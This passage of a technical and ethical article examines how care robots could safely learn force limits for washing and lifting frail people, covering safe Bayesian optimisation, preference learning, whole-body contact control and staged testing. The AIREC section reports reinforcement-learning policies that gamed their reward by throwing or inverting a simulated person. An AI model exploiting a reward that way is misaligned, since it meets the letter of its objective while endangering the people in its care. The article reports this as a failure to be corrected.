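The robot should increase its force only when that would improve her care. If it already wipes her arm clean at 2 N, it has no reason to test whether she could bear 12 N. It also should not try a higher force while an earlier trial could still produce a bruise.

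The result is sensitive to a small probability that nobody knows well. Without the nurse's check, the trial breaks even at a tear risk of about 0.55%, and it would take roughly 540 harmless trials to show that the risk is that low. The answer also changes if the benefit lasts longer. Over 365 washes, the expected gain is 347 points, so the robot would try 12 N immediately, even though the chance of tearing her skin is still 1%. A robot therefore needs a cap on the risk of injury that no expected benefit can override.

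### Raising the force inside an uncertainty band

Engineers use Bayesian optimisation to tune a machine when they can run only a few trials. The software fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. In safe Bayesian optimisation, it may choose only settings the model predicts will stay within a limit. The best-known method is SafeOpt, from 2015. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a variant called StageOpt, which first maps out the safe settings and then looks for the best one among them.

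A washing robot could use the method like this, with the woman rating her discomfort from 0 to 10 and a limit of 3:

1. A nurse gives the robot a starting set of forces that are safe for her, say up to 3 N.
2. The robot tries one of them, asks for a rating and fits a curve μ(f) to all the ratings so far. Around the curve it calculates an uncertainty band, from μ(f) − βσ(f) to μ(f) + βσ(f). Here σ(f) is the model's uncertainty at force f, and β sets how cautious the band is.
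3. It adds a new force f′ to the safe set only if some force f already in the set satisfies u(f) + L × |f′ − f| ≤ 3. Here u(f) is the top of the band, and L is the fastest that her discomfort can rise per newton.
4. From the safe forces that might help to enlarge the set, it tries the one with the widest band.
5. Once the set stops growing, it looks for the best force inside it.

Suppose the limit is 3 points, L is 0.5 points per newton, and the top of the band at 3 N is 1.5 points. The robot may then increase the force by (3 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 3 N, to 6 N. If the curve at 6 N is at 1.6 points and the band extends 0.6 either way, the top is 2.2, so the robot may add another (3 − 2.2) / 0.5 = 1.6 N, to reach 7.6 N. The steps get smaller as the top of the band approaches the limit.

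The problem is easier when harm never falls as one setting, such as a drug dose or a force, increases. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) proves that if the lowest setting is always safe and the response has no jumps, the search can reach every safe setting. Its method chooses settings where the top of the band meets the limit. That suits a trial looking for the highest tolerable dose, but it would make a robot wash as firmly as its model allows. Zero force is also a safe starting point only for wiping, because someone who is standing up may fall if the robot doesn't grip them.

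### Do the guarantees hold for a patient?

StageOpt is theoretically guaranteed, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, to keep every setting it tries during a run within the limit, where the engineer chooses δ (for example, 1%). The guarantee applies to the underlying response at each force, not to the random variation between trials, so a single stroke at a "safe" force can still hurt.

To keep this promise, the band must be wide enough. Sui and colleagues use

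β = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where s describes the noise in the ratings, γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed, and B is an upper bound on how complicated the true curve is. With B = 2, s = 0.5, γ = 3 and δ = 1%, β is about 4.1. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of such methods used a rule of thumb instead, usually β = 2. If the band of 0.6 at 6 N came from that rule, the proper band would be about twice as wide, and the robot could go only to about 6.4 N instead of 7.6 N.

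In numerical tests with the rule of thumb, the true curve left the band even in fairly easy cases. The formula does not fully solve the problem, because engineers have no reliable way to work out B, and setting it too low also led to safety violations.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) therefore propose LoSBO, which bases safety only on L and on a maximum error E for each measurement. If the woman rates her discomfort at 3 N as 1 point, and her ratings are never wrong by more than 1 point (E = 1), her true discomfort there is at most 2. With L = 0.5, the robot may go to 5 N. They report that LoSBO stayed safe on several kinds of artificial functions and performed better than the leading alternative.

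These two numbers are easier to justify for a machine than for a patient. An engineer may be able to derive L for a machine from physics or a detailed simulation, but can't use either to find how steeply a particular patient's pain can rise. Her discomfort may also jump if the pad tilts onto its edge or reaches a hidden sore. If she politely answers "0" when her discomfort is 6, the error is far larger than 1 point, and the robot would then press harder on a person it is already hurting.

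The starting set can also be wrong. A force that was safe for other patients, or for this woman last month, may be too much for an inflamed arm, and all the later steps build on the starting set.

StageOpt also assumes that the person stays the same, so in its theory a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) lets the set shrink by allowing for how much the response could have changed since the last trial. Suppose the woman's discomfort at a given force can rise by up to 0.2 points a day. After a week without a wash, the top of the band at 3 N grows from 1.5 to 2.9, so the robot may go no higher than 3.2 N. After eight days it is 3.1, and even 3 N is over the limit. If no safe setting remains, the method stops, and in care a person would have to take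 over. The method beat SafeOpt on both safety and performance with artificial data. However, it still needs a limit on how fast the response can change, and an infection that makes skin sore overnight could exceed that limit.

Bruises appear too late for a method that needs a result after each trial. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, describe a similar problem in treatment with electrical brain stimulation, where weeks pass between changes of setting and the only guide is the patient's noisy reports. They looked for an objective measure that could test a setting in seconds or minutes, but no such measure exists for a bruise that has not formed yet.

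Noise can also push the trials towards the extremes. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated patients whose response to stimulation was weak compared with the random variation in their results. When the best setting changed the result by less than 0.3 standard deviations, standard methods often failed to find it, even with 1,200 trials per run. They spent too many trials at the edges of the allowed range, where the model's predictions were least certain. For a washing robot, one of those edges is the highest force it may use. Two corrections, one of which steered the search away from the edges, made the methods work for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

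### Trials on people with spinal cord injuries

Safe Bayesian optimisation has worked in a different setting, electrical stimulation of a person's spinal cord. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns that would help one patient with paralysis in all four limbs to grip. Bad patterns can be painful, but the software tried no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe range after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 it was finding better patterns than their own best choice.

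StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, but it did not explore the strength of the current, which is the setting most like a robot's force. The researchers searched strength and frequency separately, over a narrow range. None of the 564 trials was unsafe, but the risk could still be as high as about 0.5% per trial. At 200 strokes a day, that would mean about one unsafe stroke a day.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) let their software choose the current as well. They aimed to activate one muscle group at a time in a patient with paralysed legs. After 132 starting settings based on clinical knowledge, the patient went through 504 further trials in a month. Control improved for seven of eight muscles. Three settings counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none of the three caused pain or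 physical damage.

This method is less cautious than StageOpt. It accepts a setting if the optimistic edge of the band is within the limit, so the true response may well be outside it. Wei and colleagues warn that the method could make more unsafe choices if nobody had narrowed down the settings beforehand. A robot washing a new patient would be in that position.

In both experiments, the effect of a trial was visible almost at once. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* says that some clinics let patients compare each stimulation setting with the previous one, much as they would try on glasses, and notes that patients' condition and needs change over time. A patient could compare two washing pressures in this way, but only by how they felt, and a bruise could appear later.

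### Learning from preferences and failed trials

A choice between two touches cannot show whether either one hurts. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, software that lets the user report an unacceptable trial as well as say which of two trials was better. After such a report, CrashPBO adds artificial comparisons in which that trial loses to every successful one. The model then predicts poor results for similar trials and usually searches elsewhere.

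In tests on artificial functions, about half of the possible settings were unacceptable. Failure reports cut the share of failed trials from 30% to 11%. The method also worked on three real robots. With failure reports, a pendulum failed to swing up in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 without them. Three people each tuned a small drone's backflip to their own taste in 15 trials, with two or three crashes each.

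SafeOpt had few failures when its model settings were correct, but it did no better than random search because it stayed too close to its starting point. On standard test functions, where its settings fitted less well, it had slightly more failures than CrashPBO.

Two crashes in 15 trials are a nuisance with a drone, but two painful trials in 15 would be unacceptable for a patient, and CrashPBO does not guarantee that they won't happen. It also needs at least one acceptable setting in the first comparison. Menn and colleagues define a crash as something from which the system can recover, whereas a frail person may not recover fully from an injury. Their software also never compares two failed trials, so it treats a grip that the woman merely disliked as just as bad as one that tore her skin. The people in these experiments watched the robots without being touched by them.

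### What would it take to keep every trial safe?

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a program's outputs and the program adjusts its policy, its way of choosing what to do. When such training includes safety rules, the program often breaks them during training and obeys them only on average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter goal that the program must obey the rules with every policy it tries.

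In each round, judges first say whether the results of the current policy are acceptable. From their answers, the program estimates a safety margin for each rule and uses the cautious end of the estimate. It then makes small random changes to the policy and asks which results are better and which are safer. It adjusts the policy to increase

helpfulness + η × (ln margin₁ + ln margin₂ + …)

where η sets the weight of safety. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back from the boundary. The size of each adjustment also keeps any margin from losing more than half its value in one step.

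If the assumptions hold, all the policies, including the slightly changed ones, stay within the rules with high probability. In an artificial problem with three safety rules, an older method broke a rule in about two thirds of its rounds, and the new one never did. In a test with a language model, the new method raised a helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no unsafe policies. The older method reached 2.94, but 44% of its policies were unsafe.

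"Safe" here describes the average result of a policy, so an individual wash under a safe policy could still hurt. Software simulated all the human judges, and the method needs a great many judgments. With m safety rules, the number per round is

m × N_c × M_c + (1 + m) × N × M

M_c judges check whether each of N_c results is acceptable, and M judges compare each of N pairs. The smaller version of the artificial problem used 3 × 512 × 8 + 4 × 256 × 8 = 20,480 judgments per round, or about 41 million over 2,000 rounds. The language-model experiment used about 157 million judgments.

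Someone who complains twice a week gives 104 signals a year. At that rate, one round of the smaller experiment would take 197 years and the whole run about 394,000. Even if each of 200 daily strokes counted as a judgment, the run would take about 560 years. A robot that adjusts a single force would need far fewer judgments than this program, which adjusted 18 numbers. But a method that needed a thousandth as many judgments would still take almost 400 years at two complaints a week.

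Engineers usually run the many trials a robot needs in simulation. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take small objects from a person's palm. A version rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 N of contact force in 52% of simulated runs, and the final version did so in 0.2%. The real robot, with an added limit on its kinetic energy, then made 360 handovers with 12 people and stayed below 10 N. The hard contacts during training fell on a simulated hand, but this was a flat plate with the same 50 N limit for everyone, so the robot learned to touch gently without learning what any one person could bear. Trying changes in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and a particular patient, could spare that patient some trials if the copy had roughly the right limits.

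### The case for testing with consent

A robot that slowly raises its force during ordinary washes may eventually hurt the woman when she isn't expecting it. A short, deliberate test lets her choose the time, know what is coming and stop each press herself. It can also give a clear result within minutes, while weeks of washing may produce only a few ambiguous winces.

Suppose the robot never needs more than 10 N to hold her arm. A nurse examines the skin and sets a ceiling of 15 N. The robot presses a soft, flat pad against one spot, starting at 2 N and adding 1 N per second. If she stops it at 12 N and usually takes a second to react, the robot records a threshold of about 11 N. If the force reaches 15 N and she hasn't stopped the test, the robot releases her arm and records "above 15 N". The second result doesn't give her exact threshold, but it shows that the 10 N needed for this task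 is below it, and the test may have caused no pain.

The robot's force should rise only while the person holds the switch down, and it should fall as soon as she lets go. This protects someone who faints or drops the switch. A person whose hand cramps may be unable to let go, so a carer should hold a second switch.

The pain-onset studies are encouraging for such tests because presses up to the first pain caused at most minor marks, but the volunteers were healthy. A switch protects only against harm the person can feel. The woman who bruises at 25 N without pain would keep holding it down at 30 N, so someone who has examined her skin has to set the ceiling. A straight press is also a poor guide to how much dragging her skin can take.

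A person who has agreed to be washed by a robot must agree separately to be tested by it. She should know that the robot will raise the force on purpose, how far it may go, that a bruise could appear later, and that she can refuse and still get her usual wash. A robot that tries slightly firmer strokes during ordinary care is also experimenting on her, even if nobody calls it that. She should have the same information about those strokes and be able to switch off the testing.

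### Should a robot explore on someone who cannot object?

When a robot exploring a person's limits strokes them in a way that hurts, it repeats the mistake until somebody notices. If the person objects to each painful stroke with probability r, independently each time, the first objection comes after an average of 1/r painful strokes, which is two when r = 0.5 and fifty when r = 0.02. If the person never objects, the robot keeps hurting them until someone else sees the harm.

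She would also be taking the risk for very little information. If she reacts in the same way whether or not a touch hurts, the robot learns nothing about her pain from a firmer stroke. Skin checks could reveal bruises, but only after the robot had caused them. The lack of information and her inability to agree to the risk together make a strong case against letting a robot try higher forces on people who cannot object.

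One objection to a ban is that human carers explore too. A nurse with a new patient presses a little harder, watches the patient's face and eases off if needed. But a good nurse notices changes in breathing or muscle tension that a robot may miss, and can stop for reasons that nobody programmed. A more serious objection is that a ban could leave the people with the greatest needs with the least suitable robots, since the robots would learn mostly from people who can speak up.

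A robot can learn about these patients in less risky ways. A nurse who knows the woman can show it how firmly to wash her. It can use results from similar patients who agreed to be tested. It can also try wiping more lightly and check whether the skin still gets clean. Loosening a grip that keeps her from falling would not be safe.

Depending on the law, a relative or legal representative may be able to agree to a test on her behalf, but she still needs a way to stop it. If she pulls her arm away or cries out, the test should end, whatever they have signed. A carer who knows how she shows pain should be there with a stop switch and check her skin before and afterwards. Because a firmer, faster wash saves carers time, whoever sets the limit on discomfort should not be under pressure to finish the round.

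### The harm of never trying

A robot that may only lower its force cannot undo its response to a false alarm. If it mistakes a shiver for pain and loosens its grip, it will hold the person less securely from then on. Wiping too gently can also lead to the injury it was meant to prevent, because it can leave behind sweat and urine that weaken the skin.

On the earlier scale, where a skin tear counts as a loss of 5,000 points, daily washes that are each 1 point worse than they could be lose 365 points a year, so they take almost 14 years to add up to one skin tear. For wiping, it therefore makes sense to accept a slightly worse result for a long time. The losses from a loose grip can add up much faster. Suppose a loose grip adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall each time she stands up, and a fall counts as a loss of 20,000 points. The expected loss is then 20 points each time, which adds up to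 a skin tear after 250 times, or about two months if she stands up four times a day.

A carer can correct an overcautious limit without letting the robot experiment. If the woman asks for a firmer wash, or a nurse finds her skin healthy but still dirty, the nurse can restore a force that caused no harm before. The nurse should check that the woman's health and medicines haven't changed since then, and examine her skin again over the following days. If the robot still cannot hold her securely within her limit, a person should lift her.

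## What happens when the robot touches several parts of the body at once?

The robot has to reach across the woman's body to wash her far arm. While the sponge touches her arm, the robot's forearm may rest on her abdomen and press against her hip. Each place has its own limit, and the robot often cannot change the force at one without changing it at the others.

### Why relieving one place can hurt another

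A rigid robot forearm that touches the body in two places works like a seesaw. Suppose it presses on a person's abdomen and hip, and the robot tilts it around a point halfway between them. If the forearm rises 5 mm at the abdomen, it sinks 5 mm at the hip. If the soft tissue in both places pushes back with 0.5 N for every millimetre of indentation, the force on the abdomen falls by 2.5 N and the force on the hip rises by 2.5 N.

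Raising the whole forearm would relieve both places, but it could pull the sponge off her arm. Sometimes no position keeps both forces within her limits. Suppose the robot is at the end of its reach and presses on her with 12 N in total, while her comfort limits are 5 N at the abdomen and 6 N at the hip. However the robot divides the 12 N, it exceeds at least one limit. It has to approach her arm from another side or leave the job to a carer.

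Yielding only at the hand does not solve this problem, because the pressure comes from further up the arm. *GentleHumanoid* notes that force-adapting methods typically yield only at the hand, and makes the robot's whole upper body yield, including the elbows and shoulders. This softens every contact, but the robot still needs a way to decide which one to relieve first.

### Ranking the robot's goals

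*PrioriTouch* (2025) describes software that makes this decision by ranking the robot's goals. One goal is to keep the sponge on its planned path, and the others are to keep the force on each body part below the person's comfort limit. The robot pursues each goal using only movements that do not disturb the goals ranked above it.

If you lay your palm flat on a table, you can still swing your elbow up and down without moving your hand. Engineers call such free movements the null space. A sponge's position and tilt take six numbers to describe, so an arm with seven joints usually has only one free movement left once the sponge is in place. If the robot ranks the sponge goal first, it can ease the force on the abdomen only by swinging its elbow. Ranking the abdomen first lowers the force there but may let the sponge stray from its path.

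The software combines the goals by adding up the torques they ask for:

τ = N₁τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + N₃τ₃ + …

Here τ₁ is the set of joint torques for the top goal, τ₂ is the set for the next goal, and so on. N₁ changes nothing, and each later N removes the part of the torques that would disturb a higher goal. For a force goal, the more the force exceeds the limit, the faster the arm backs away from the body.

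The software reduces each complaint to a body part and one of four changes in force. A complaint about the abdomen changes the limit there and is also evidence that the abdomen should rank higher.

Seven body parts can be ranked in 5,040 ways, too many to try on anyone. *PrioriTouch* therefore uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns which choices work well in which situations. The situation here consists of the force on each body part, the sponge's distance from its planned position, and the places in the ranking that the program has already filled. Starting at the top, the program gives each remaining candidate a score and picks the highest:

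score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

The setting α controls how readily the program tries something it knows little about. In an invented example, the abdomen has a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while the hip has a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The abdomen ranks first when α = 0, but the hip ranks first when α = 1, with a score of 0.9 against 0.7. The program then calculates new scores for the next place, because whatever ranks first leaves less freedom for the rest.

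A ranking only decides where the excess force goes. With limits of 5 N on the abdomen and 6 N on the hip, ranking the abdomen first leaves 5 N there and 7 N on the hip. That may be tolerable if 6 N is only the force she prefers, but not if her hip bruises at 6.5 N. It would be safer to keep harm thresholds out of the ranking and make the robot withdraw when it cannot respect all of them.

### Practising on a digital twin

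The bonus for uncertainty makes the program try rankings that may turn out badly, and a bad ranking can suddenly increase the force somewhere else on the body. So the robot tries them on a digital twin of itself and the person. After a complaint it goes through five steps:

1. It records the complaint, updates the limit for that body part and stores the positions of both bodies and all the contacts.
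2. It moves its arm away from the person to a safe position.
3. It sets up the digital twin in the stored position.
4. It tries rankings on the twin and learns from the results until its choice settles.
5. It returns to the person and continues with the new ranking.

The practice took 52 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds once the robot's estimates had improved. A woman who complained four times during a wash might lie wet for around three minutes while the robot practised.

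The program tries out forces on the twin instead of on her, but the twin cannot show what hurts her because it contains only the limits that the robot has estimated so far. If the robot's estimate for her abdomen is 30 N and the true limit is 15 N, the program may settle on a ranking that puts 29 N there and count it as a success.

The simulated forces can be wrong too. In the bathing study, an overhead depth camera and posture-recognition software set the twin's position. If tissue pushes back at 0.5 N per millimetre, a twin whose abdomen lies 1 cm too low would underestimate the force by 5 N. With a cruder model of the body's shape, which had a 75% fit, the program needed about 12% more complaints to learn. This suggests that the learning can cope with moderate errors in shape, but it doesn't show how closely the twin's forces match those on a person.

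To make their simulated bather more realistic, He and colleagues pushed a robot arm into a medical manikin, recorded the force at each depth, and adjusted the simulated body to match. The simulated body's joints also give way under pressure, so a push on the forearm can move the arm. A twin of a particular patient would need similar measurements on her own body, since a manikin is a poor guide to how soft her abdomen is or how stiff her shoulder has become.

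### Are the starting limits low enough?

Until someone complains, the robot uses the starting limits described earlier. Each is 0.7 times a published pain limit, multiplied by the survey ratio S, which is at most 1.

The 98 people in that survey looked at a sketch of a home-helper robot made of soft, inflated material and marked where on the body they would accept its touch as practical help, in an emergency or as a gesture of sympathy. No robot touched them. Their average age was 58, and half reported a disability, so they resemble care recipients more closely than most volunteers in robot studies do. Right-handed people tended to choose their right arm or hand for light support and their back for firmer support. These answers are useful for deciding where a robot should hold someone.

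The table of pain limits by Behrens and colleagues has separate columns for slow pushes and sudden impacts, and separate rows for the bone and the shoulder muscle of the upper arm. *PrioriTouch* doesn't specify which column it uses, or the value of S for the upper arm. The table below compares these choices, assuming S is 1. The last column uses the pain-onset formula for slow pushes, since a robot arm that leans on someone presses slowly.

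| Published limit | Value | Starting limit | Women whom a slow push at the starting limit would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-arm bone, slow push | 70 N | 49 N | 67% |
| Shoulder muscle, slow push | 100 N | 70 N | 71% |
| Shoulder muscle, impact | 110 N | 77 N | 77% |
| Upper-arm bone, impact | 150 N | 105 N | 98% |

Even the lowest of these starting limits would protect all but the most sensitive 5% of women only if S were about 0.4. This seems unlikely, because arms and hands were the most popular choice in the survey.

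For other parts of the body, the ratio makes the limit too low to be useful. S is close to zero for the buttocks, so a robot washing them would exceed its limit with almost any touch.

Wiping takes only a few newtons, so the sponge may never come near a limit of 49 N. The robot's forearm could come near it by leaning on a woman while the camera's view is blocked. The force goal for that body part has no effect until the force exceeds the limit, so with a limit this high, many women would have to complain of pain before the robot backed away.

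### How well did the ranking work?

The researchers first had two to four simulated spheres push against a robot arm. Each sphere stood for a body part with its own limit. They compared their program with a simpler bandit that scored every body part separately. With two spheres, the simpler bandit did about as well. As the number of spheres grew, the new program needed fewer complaints than the bandit to find the right order.

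In simulated bed bathing, the arm touched seven regions of the body along four paths, on three simulated people with different preferences. The program exceeded their limits significantly less often than a fixed ranking did, and less often than a rule that moved a body part up the ranking whenever the force there got too high. The fixed ranking sometimes finished faster but was less comfortable. An older method for reaching through clutter, adapted to this task, exceeded the limits roughly three times as often as the new program.

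Next, a real arm reached through a maze of upright cylinders, each assigned the force limit of a different body part. When the arm pressed too hard on a cylinder, it withdrew, practised on the twin and tried again, and it reached its goal. This shows that the five steps work together on real hardware, although the cylinders, unlike people, don't breathe, flinch or bruise.

Finally, eight people with no visible mobility limitations lay still, pretending they could not move, while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. They said when a contact was uncomfortable. Each person tried both the new program and the rule that reacts to excess force, and rated each from 1 to 5.

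| | Rule that reacts to excess force | *PrioriTouch* |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants preferred *PrioriTouch*. A split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if people chose by coin toss. Judging by the ratings, they probably preferred it mainly because it cleaned better. The difference in comfort was 0.17 points, while ratings of the older rule typically varied by about 0.6. Both methods felt comfortable to people who could speak up at once. One participant said that both got stuck at first. The study suggests that people will put up with the pauses and the complaints procedure, but it doesn't show whether the robot would learn safe limits for someone frail.

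A newer system from the same research group tries to prevent excess force before anyone has to complain. Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TACTIC*, fitted a robot arm with 22 touch sensors. About 12 times a second, the program compares 100 possible movements and predicts what each would do to the contacts along the arm. For a contact k, it calculates

v = n · J · u

where u is the speed of each joint, J converts joint speeds into the movement of the contact point, and n is the direction away from the body. A positive v means that this part of the arm is moving away from the person. If the force at a contact is already above the safe limit, the program allows only movements for which v is not negative there.

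The robot turned a 21 kg manikin onto its side in 12 of 20 attempts and repositioned its legs in 14 of 20. An expert operating the arm by remote control succeeded every time but exceeded the force limit more often. In a simulated maze, removing the touch sensors and the map of nearby surfaces cut the success rate from 87% to 64% and more than doubled the number of moments with unsafe force. Madan and colleagues write that judging comfort will require tests with people. Their system also takes the force limit as a fixed input, so the limit would have to be determined some other way.

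### Why lifting has a minimum force

During a wash the bed carries the woman's weight, so the robot can always press more lightly. When the robot lifts her, its arms have to carry that weight themselves. If her mass is m and she accelerates upwards at a, the total upward force is

F = m × (9.81 + a)

To hold a 50 kg person still, the robot must support her with a total upward force of about 490 N, or about 540 N if it starts the lift at 1 metre per second squared. Moving slowly removes the extra 50 N, but the robot still has to supply the 490 N unless the bed, a sling or the person's own legs take some of it.

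The robot can still change the pressure. Suppose its two forearms each support her over 20 by 10 cm, or 400 square centimetres in total. The average pressure is then about 1.2 N per square centimetre. If the forearms touch her only along two narrow strips totalling 100 square centimetres, it rises to 4.9 N per square centimetre. The median healthy woman in the pain-onset study felt pain at 5.8 N per square centimetre on the upper-arm bone and at about 11.5 N on the thigh muscle. The study's figures come from a small disc pressed for seconds. A transfer takes longer, and a larger area may start to hurt at a lower pressure.

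Force limits from such studies are of little use for lifting. If the two arms share the weight equally, each pushes with 245 N, but Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 140 N for a slow push on the thigh. A robot that applied this limit to each arm could not pick her up. Limits for lifting have to cover pressure, shear, duration and the strain on her joints.

The seesaw problem also occurs with larger forces. Suppose one robot arm is under her back and the other is under her thighs, 60 cm apart, and her centre of mass is 20 cm from the arm under her back. If her body stays fairly rigid, that arm carries two thirds of her weight, or 327 N, and the other carries 164 N. If her thighs hurt and the robot moves the second arm 20 cm further towards her knees, the load there falls to 123 N, but the load on her back rises to 368 N.

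The angle of the arms also affects how hard they press. If they form a V, with each side sloping at 30 degrees, and her clothes slide freely, each arm has to press into her with 283 N to hold her up. If there is enough friction between the arms and her clothes, the pressing force can fall to 212 N, but each arm then also applies 123 N of shear, which could be worse for someone whose skin tears easily.

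If she complains in mid-air, the robot therefore has few good options. It can't withdraw its arms and practise on a digital twin, and an emergency stop leaves her hanging with the same pressure on the same places. The robot can shift her weight slightly, but the best response is usually to set her down on the nearest safe surface. It should check for sore places before it lifts her, perhaps by taking part of her weight while the bed supports the rest.

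### Choosing where to hold someone

Japanese researchers worked on these problems long before the current humanoids. RIBA, a robot that lifted people between bed and wheelchair, had touch sensors in its arms and a soft covering of urethane foam. Its developer, the research institute RIKEN (2009), wrote that the design guaranteed safety and comfort. Foam spreads the load, but it cannot guarantee safety or comfort for someone with a fragile hip.

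Ding, Ikeura and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement of human body stiffness for lifting-up motion generation*, proposed reducing pain by placing RIBA's arms under the softest parts of the body. This makes sense because soft tissue moulds to the arm and enlarges the contact area. But the softest parts are not always the least sensitive to pain, as the abdomen's low pain threshold shows. Ding, Ikeura and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of Comfort Lift-up Motion for using Nusing-Care Assistant Robot*, then measured people's postures and the contact forces on them during different lifts to test a method for generating comfortable lifts automatically.

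*Human-Comfort Evaluation for a Patient-Transfer Robot Through a Human–Robot Mechanical Model* (2024) built a comfort score from mechanical calculations and a questionnaire. It used the score to choose the lifting points and posture for a two-armed robot, and reported that this reduced the contact force and the burden on the waist by 44.2%. Since the person's weight stayed the same, the reduction presumably came from less squeezing or from moving load away from a badly placed contact. A reduction this large suggests that where and how a robot holds someone can matter as much as how gently it moves.

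### AIREC and the 15 kg mannequin

AIREC, a humanoid lifting robot that Miller and colleagues presented in November 2026, moved a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. RIBA and similar robots needed a carer to help with steps such as lifting the person's legs.

The robot learned the movement in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn more reward. The researchers also trained a baseline program, which earned most of its reward for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair. On the longer of two routes, they trained it five times from different random starting points. Two of the programs threw the simulated person into the air, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, one flipped them through a full turn, and one succeeded. All five had learned to collect the reward as written, which did not cover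 how the robot should move the person.

Miller and colleagues added a rule that pays for progress only while the robot stays close to the person. It multiplies the reward for transport by

gate = 1 / (1 + exp((d − 0.3) / k))

where d is the largest distance, in metres, between selected points on the robot's arms and matching points on the person, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. With k = 0.05, an invented value, the robot gets 88% of the reward at a distance of 20 cm and 2% at 50 cm. Throwing someone no longer pays. The researchers also gave the program a rough path for the person's body to follow, and chose the matching points so that the hands support a shoulder and a thigh. With these additions, every training run produced a similar carry.

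Closeness is still a poor measure of comfort, because the gate stays open whether the arms support the person gently or crush them. When the researchers added random pushes of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest to imitate sudden movements, the program learned to wrap a hand over the shoulder and hold the body closer. This should make a fall less likely, but it may also increase the pressure on the shoulder and chest, and nobody measured by how much.

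The demonstration on the real robot was more limited than the simulation. AIREC replayed recorded movements at a third of the original speed and did not adjust them when the mannequin moved. The researchers had measured the mannequin, matched the simulated room to the real one, and loosely tied the mannequin's wrists and knees together. Even so, the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and the researchers give no success rate. While the robot lowered the mannequin into the chair, several joints were close to their limits, causing frequent safety stops, each of which would have left a patient suspended above the seat.

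The mannequin weighed 15 kg, so a 50 kg person held in the same way would feel more than three times the pressure. AIREC isn't strong enough to hold someone that heavy. Miller and colleagues estimate that each shoulder would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, but its motors are rated at 220. Their estimate roughly matches the torque on one arm supporting the whole person plus its own 25 kg half a metre from the shoulder (75 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 368). If both arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 245 newton-metres, still more than the motors' rating.

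There are almost no data on comfort. AIREC had no touch sensors on its body during these trials, and the researchers report no contact force, pressure or shear on the mannequin. They also don't report how far the lift bent or pulled the mannequin's joints, though such movement could injure a patient with a weak shoulder even at low pressure. The mannequin was hard plastic, so it couldn't report discomfort or show bruising. The researchers call whole-body touch sensing imperative for future versions and suggest yielding control like that used in *GentleHumanoid* as further protection.

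Some of this could be added to training now. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a humanoid trained with a simulated partner whose solid body pushes back. The program earns reward when the contact force stays within a comfortable range and loses reward when the wrong part of the robot touches the person. A lifting robot could train the same way, with a pressure range for each place on the body. For the woman in her eighties, the upper limit of each range would have to come from her own skin checks and reactions. The training would also have to include people for whom no hold stays within every range, so that the robot learns to leave them in bed and call a carer.

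## What must be shown before such a robot touches patients?

No single test can show that a learning robot is safe for a frail patient. A computer can simulate ten thousand patients overnight, but it can't test the robot on real skin. A trial in a care home can, but few people can take part, and a mistake could hurt one of them. Developers therefore need a series of tests, starting with ones that can't hurt anyone, and a robot should have to pass each test before going on to the next.

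### From simulated people to patients

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people with hidden thresholds | How often the program exceeds a person's true limit while it learns | How real people feel, react or bruise |
| Mannequin with force sensors | What load the real robot puts on a body, even when a part fails | Whether that load hurts |
| Patient simulator that shows pain | Whether the robot notices a reaction and eases off in time | Whether patients react in the same way |
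| Healthy volunteers | How well the learned limit matches the person's own | Whether fragile skin would survive |
| Supervised trial with patients | Comfort, cleanliness and common injuries | Rare injuries |

A simulated person needs at least two hidden numbers for each place on the body: the load at which pain begins and the load that causes injury. The learning program receives only winces, complaints and delayed bruises, while a separate program compares every force with the hidden numbers, which nobody can do with a real patient.

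The mannequin test needs the real robot, water and soap. Sensors under the mannequin's artificial skin measure the load at the point of contact, so they can detect a tight cuff or a tilted pad that the robot's own sensors miss. They should measure shear as well as pressure. Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, such as by cutting the power during a wash or feeding the robot a false force reading. They could also make a skin that tears at a known load, but they would first have to compare it with old people's skin.

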